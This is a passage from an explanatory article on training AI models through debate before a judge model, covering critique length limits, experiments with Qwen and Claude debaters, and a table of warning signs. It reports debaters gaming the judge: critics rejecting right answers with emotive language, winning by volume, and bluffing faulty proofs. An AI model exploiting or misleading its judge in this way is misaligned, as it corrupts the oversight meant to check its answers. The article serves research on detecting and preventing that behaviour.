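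How much a word limit hinders a critic depends on the kind of error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer minimised a quantity by assuming that a certain cubic equation could have three positive solutions at the edge of its range. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution there, and the judge agreed. That objection fits easily into 100 words, but one that depends on how several distant steps interact may not. The researchers acknowledge that their limits can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

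Designers can reduce the drawbacks of limits by restricting only what the judge reads. The DeepMind critic could reason privately at any length before it wrote its critique. Limits on the proposer's solution also seem risky. When the researchers made an unopposed proposer write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

Even with a penalty for extra words, training will teach a critic to write another fifty if the votes they win outweigh the penalty. The designer therefore has to track how long the critiques are.

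### A critic that rejected right answers

The judge did worse in the maths experiment where the critic learned to praise a solution and then denounce it in the last turn. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both proposer and critic, and the judge was either a much smaller Llama model or an untrained copy of the Qwen model. The critic spoke once in the short format, while in the long format the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

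The proposer's solutions became more accurate in both formats. With the smaller judge, they ended up more accurate than an unopposed proposer's and less accurate than those of a model trained on true answers. But in the long format, this judge rejected correct solutions much more often after the first 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. The proposer could still improve, presumably because correct solutions won somewhat more often than wrong ones.

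Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and the judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the researchers had handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Another difference is that each message could also run to 768 tokens, nearly four times the longest critique DeepMind allowed. The published curves also come from a single random seed. With so many differences, nobody can say which mattered most.

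The two studies suggest that the number of rounds matters less than who gets the extra turn. In the DeepMind study, the proposer got it and could answer a bluff. In the Qwen experiment, the long format also gave the proposer a reply, but the critic then had the last word. A designer who adds a round should probably give the final turn to the side that an unanswered claim would hurt more, which in these formats is the proposer.

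Training can also end in degenerate strategies that exploit the other player or convey nothing, as Guan and Hou reported for small models trained on prover-estimator debate.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Training a model for every candidate format is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper way to imitate training. The team sampled many attempts without updating the model and kept those that did best with the judge. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question.

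To imitate more training, the team picked the best from a larger number of attempts. This selection ranges from none with one attempt to strong with twenty. The team chose the critic's attempts the same way, except that the best critique was the one that most reduced the judge's belief in the solution. It then measured how many of the selected solutions were right.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that answered with one word. The 28 questions came from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

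| Task | Selection by the judge alone | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of then adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Won more verdicts, with fewer right answers | More right answers | More again |
| Grid puzzles | About 20 points more accurate | More right answers | More again |
| Lean proofs | Some exploitation of the judge | More right answers | Fewer right answers, more verdicts won |

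On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more. One likely reason rebuttals hurt there is that the judge had to decide whether a proof would pass without running the proof checker. The proposer's prompt forbade it to concede, so it defended faulty proofs with confident arguments that the judge couldn't test.

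Selecting harsher critics made no significant difference. One programming question shows how little the judge may check. A token starts at the centre of a tree with several equal arms and moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the average number of moves. The proposed formula was wrong but matched the worked example in the question. One critique used a tree with two arms of length one, calculated an average of 6 moves, and concluded that the formula matched by accident. The judge gave this solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique used the same tree but gave the true average as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because the token needs one move to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique was therefore right that the formula fails for this tree, but its own average was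 also wrong.

Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, which seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result. The proposer in Arcadia's test could only choose among 50 solutions that the original model had already written. A proposer in real training keeps changing and may find arguments that a fixed critic always misses.

Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its imitation of training can't show tricks that spread from one question to another, which may be the ones training favours most. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. The team used few questions and chose ones that Sonnet usually got wrong, though a repeat with 30 randomly selected questions showed the same general pattern. It also stopped at one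 rebuttal, because the number of calls multiplies with every turn. Given these limits, a format that passes this test may still fail in training, but one that already lets the judge be fooled under best-of-ten selection is probably not worth training on.

### Signs to watch during training

A designer needs some questions that have known answers and never contribute to the reward. Where there are no known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge that takes no part in training.

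| Sign | Likely cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts more wrong answers | The proposer is exploiting it | A critic, a rebuttal or a stronger judge |
| The judge rejects more right answers | The critic is exploiting it | Shorter critiques, or the last turn for the proposer |
| Critiques get longer | The critic is winning by volume | A higher price per extra word |
| The judge's replies get shorter | It may be repeating a debater's argument | Reading a sample of its reasoning |
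| The critic stops conceding | Conceding earns it nothing | No early endings on the critic's word |
| More questions go unanswered | Dodging, too many questions or too few words | A different change for each cause |

*Judge accuracy.* The simple percentage of correct verdicts can hide a lot. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

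MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 70 of the 75 right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. It is 85% accurate, with a coefficient of 0.58. After some training it accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 79%, but the coefficient falls to 0.34.

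The designer still has to track wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately, because they call for opposite changes. Reliably detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 10% to 20% takes about 200 correct solutions at each check. Detecting the same rise in wrongful acceptances takes about 200 incorrect solutions, which means about 800 questions if the model gets three quarters right.

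A second judge that the debaters never train against is a useful cross-check. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under their training judge with those under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks specific to the training judge. If a debater's win rate rises with the training judge but not with the second judge, the designer should stop and read transcripts. Carro and colleagues still call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

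In the DeepMind study, the clearest warning sign was critiques that kept getting longer, and the fix that worked was a word limit. Changes in the length of the judge's replies are harder to interpret. With an unopposed proposer, they shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's checking became more superficial. But the weakened judge's replies also got shorter in the rebuttal format, where its verdicts were better than in the other two formats.

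*Concessions.* The critic's concession rate is useful when compared with the share of solutions that are right. If 75% are right and the critic concedes only 10% of the time, it must be objecting to right answers in at least 65% of debates. The judge should then give no weight to the fact that the critic objects, and the protocol should stop ending debates when the critic agrees, because agreement has become rare and its absence means little. Allowing draws didn't help in DeepMind's preliminary runs. But when the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so fairly well. A designer with some labelled questions could use a few to reward honest concessions and measure progress on the others.

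*Unanswered questions.* These formats had critiques rather than questions, so designers have to collect this evidence themselves by counting the questions asked in each debate and the share that get no answer. If the share rises while the number of questions stays level, the debaters are learning to dodge, and the protocol should allow one more repeat or impose a larger penalty. If the number of questions rises, the questioner may be flooding the other side, and the protocol should instead cap open questions. If replies keep running into the word limit, the limit may be preventing complete answers.

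These checks are still needed when the win rate is steady, because both debaters may be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by pairing each version of the proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic at about 25%, with no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

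When a sign shows that the limits need changing, it is best to change one at a time and then repeat the length tests with both the trained debaters and debaters told to evade. Training should probably resume from a version of the model saved before the sign appeared, since a model that has learned to win by volume or bluffing may keep doing so under the new limit.
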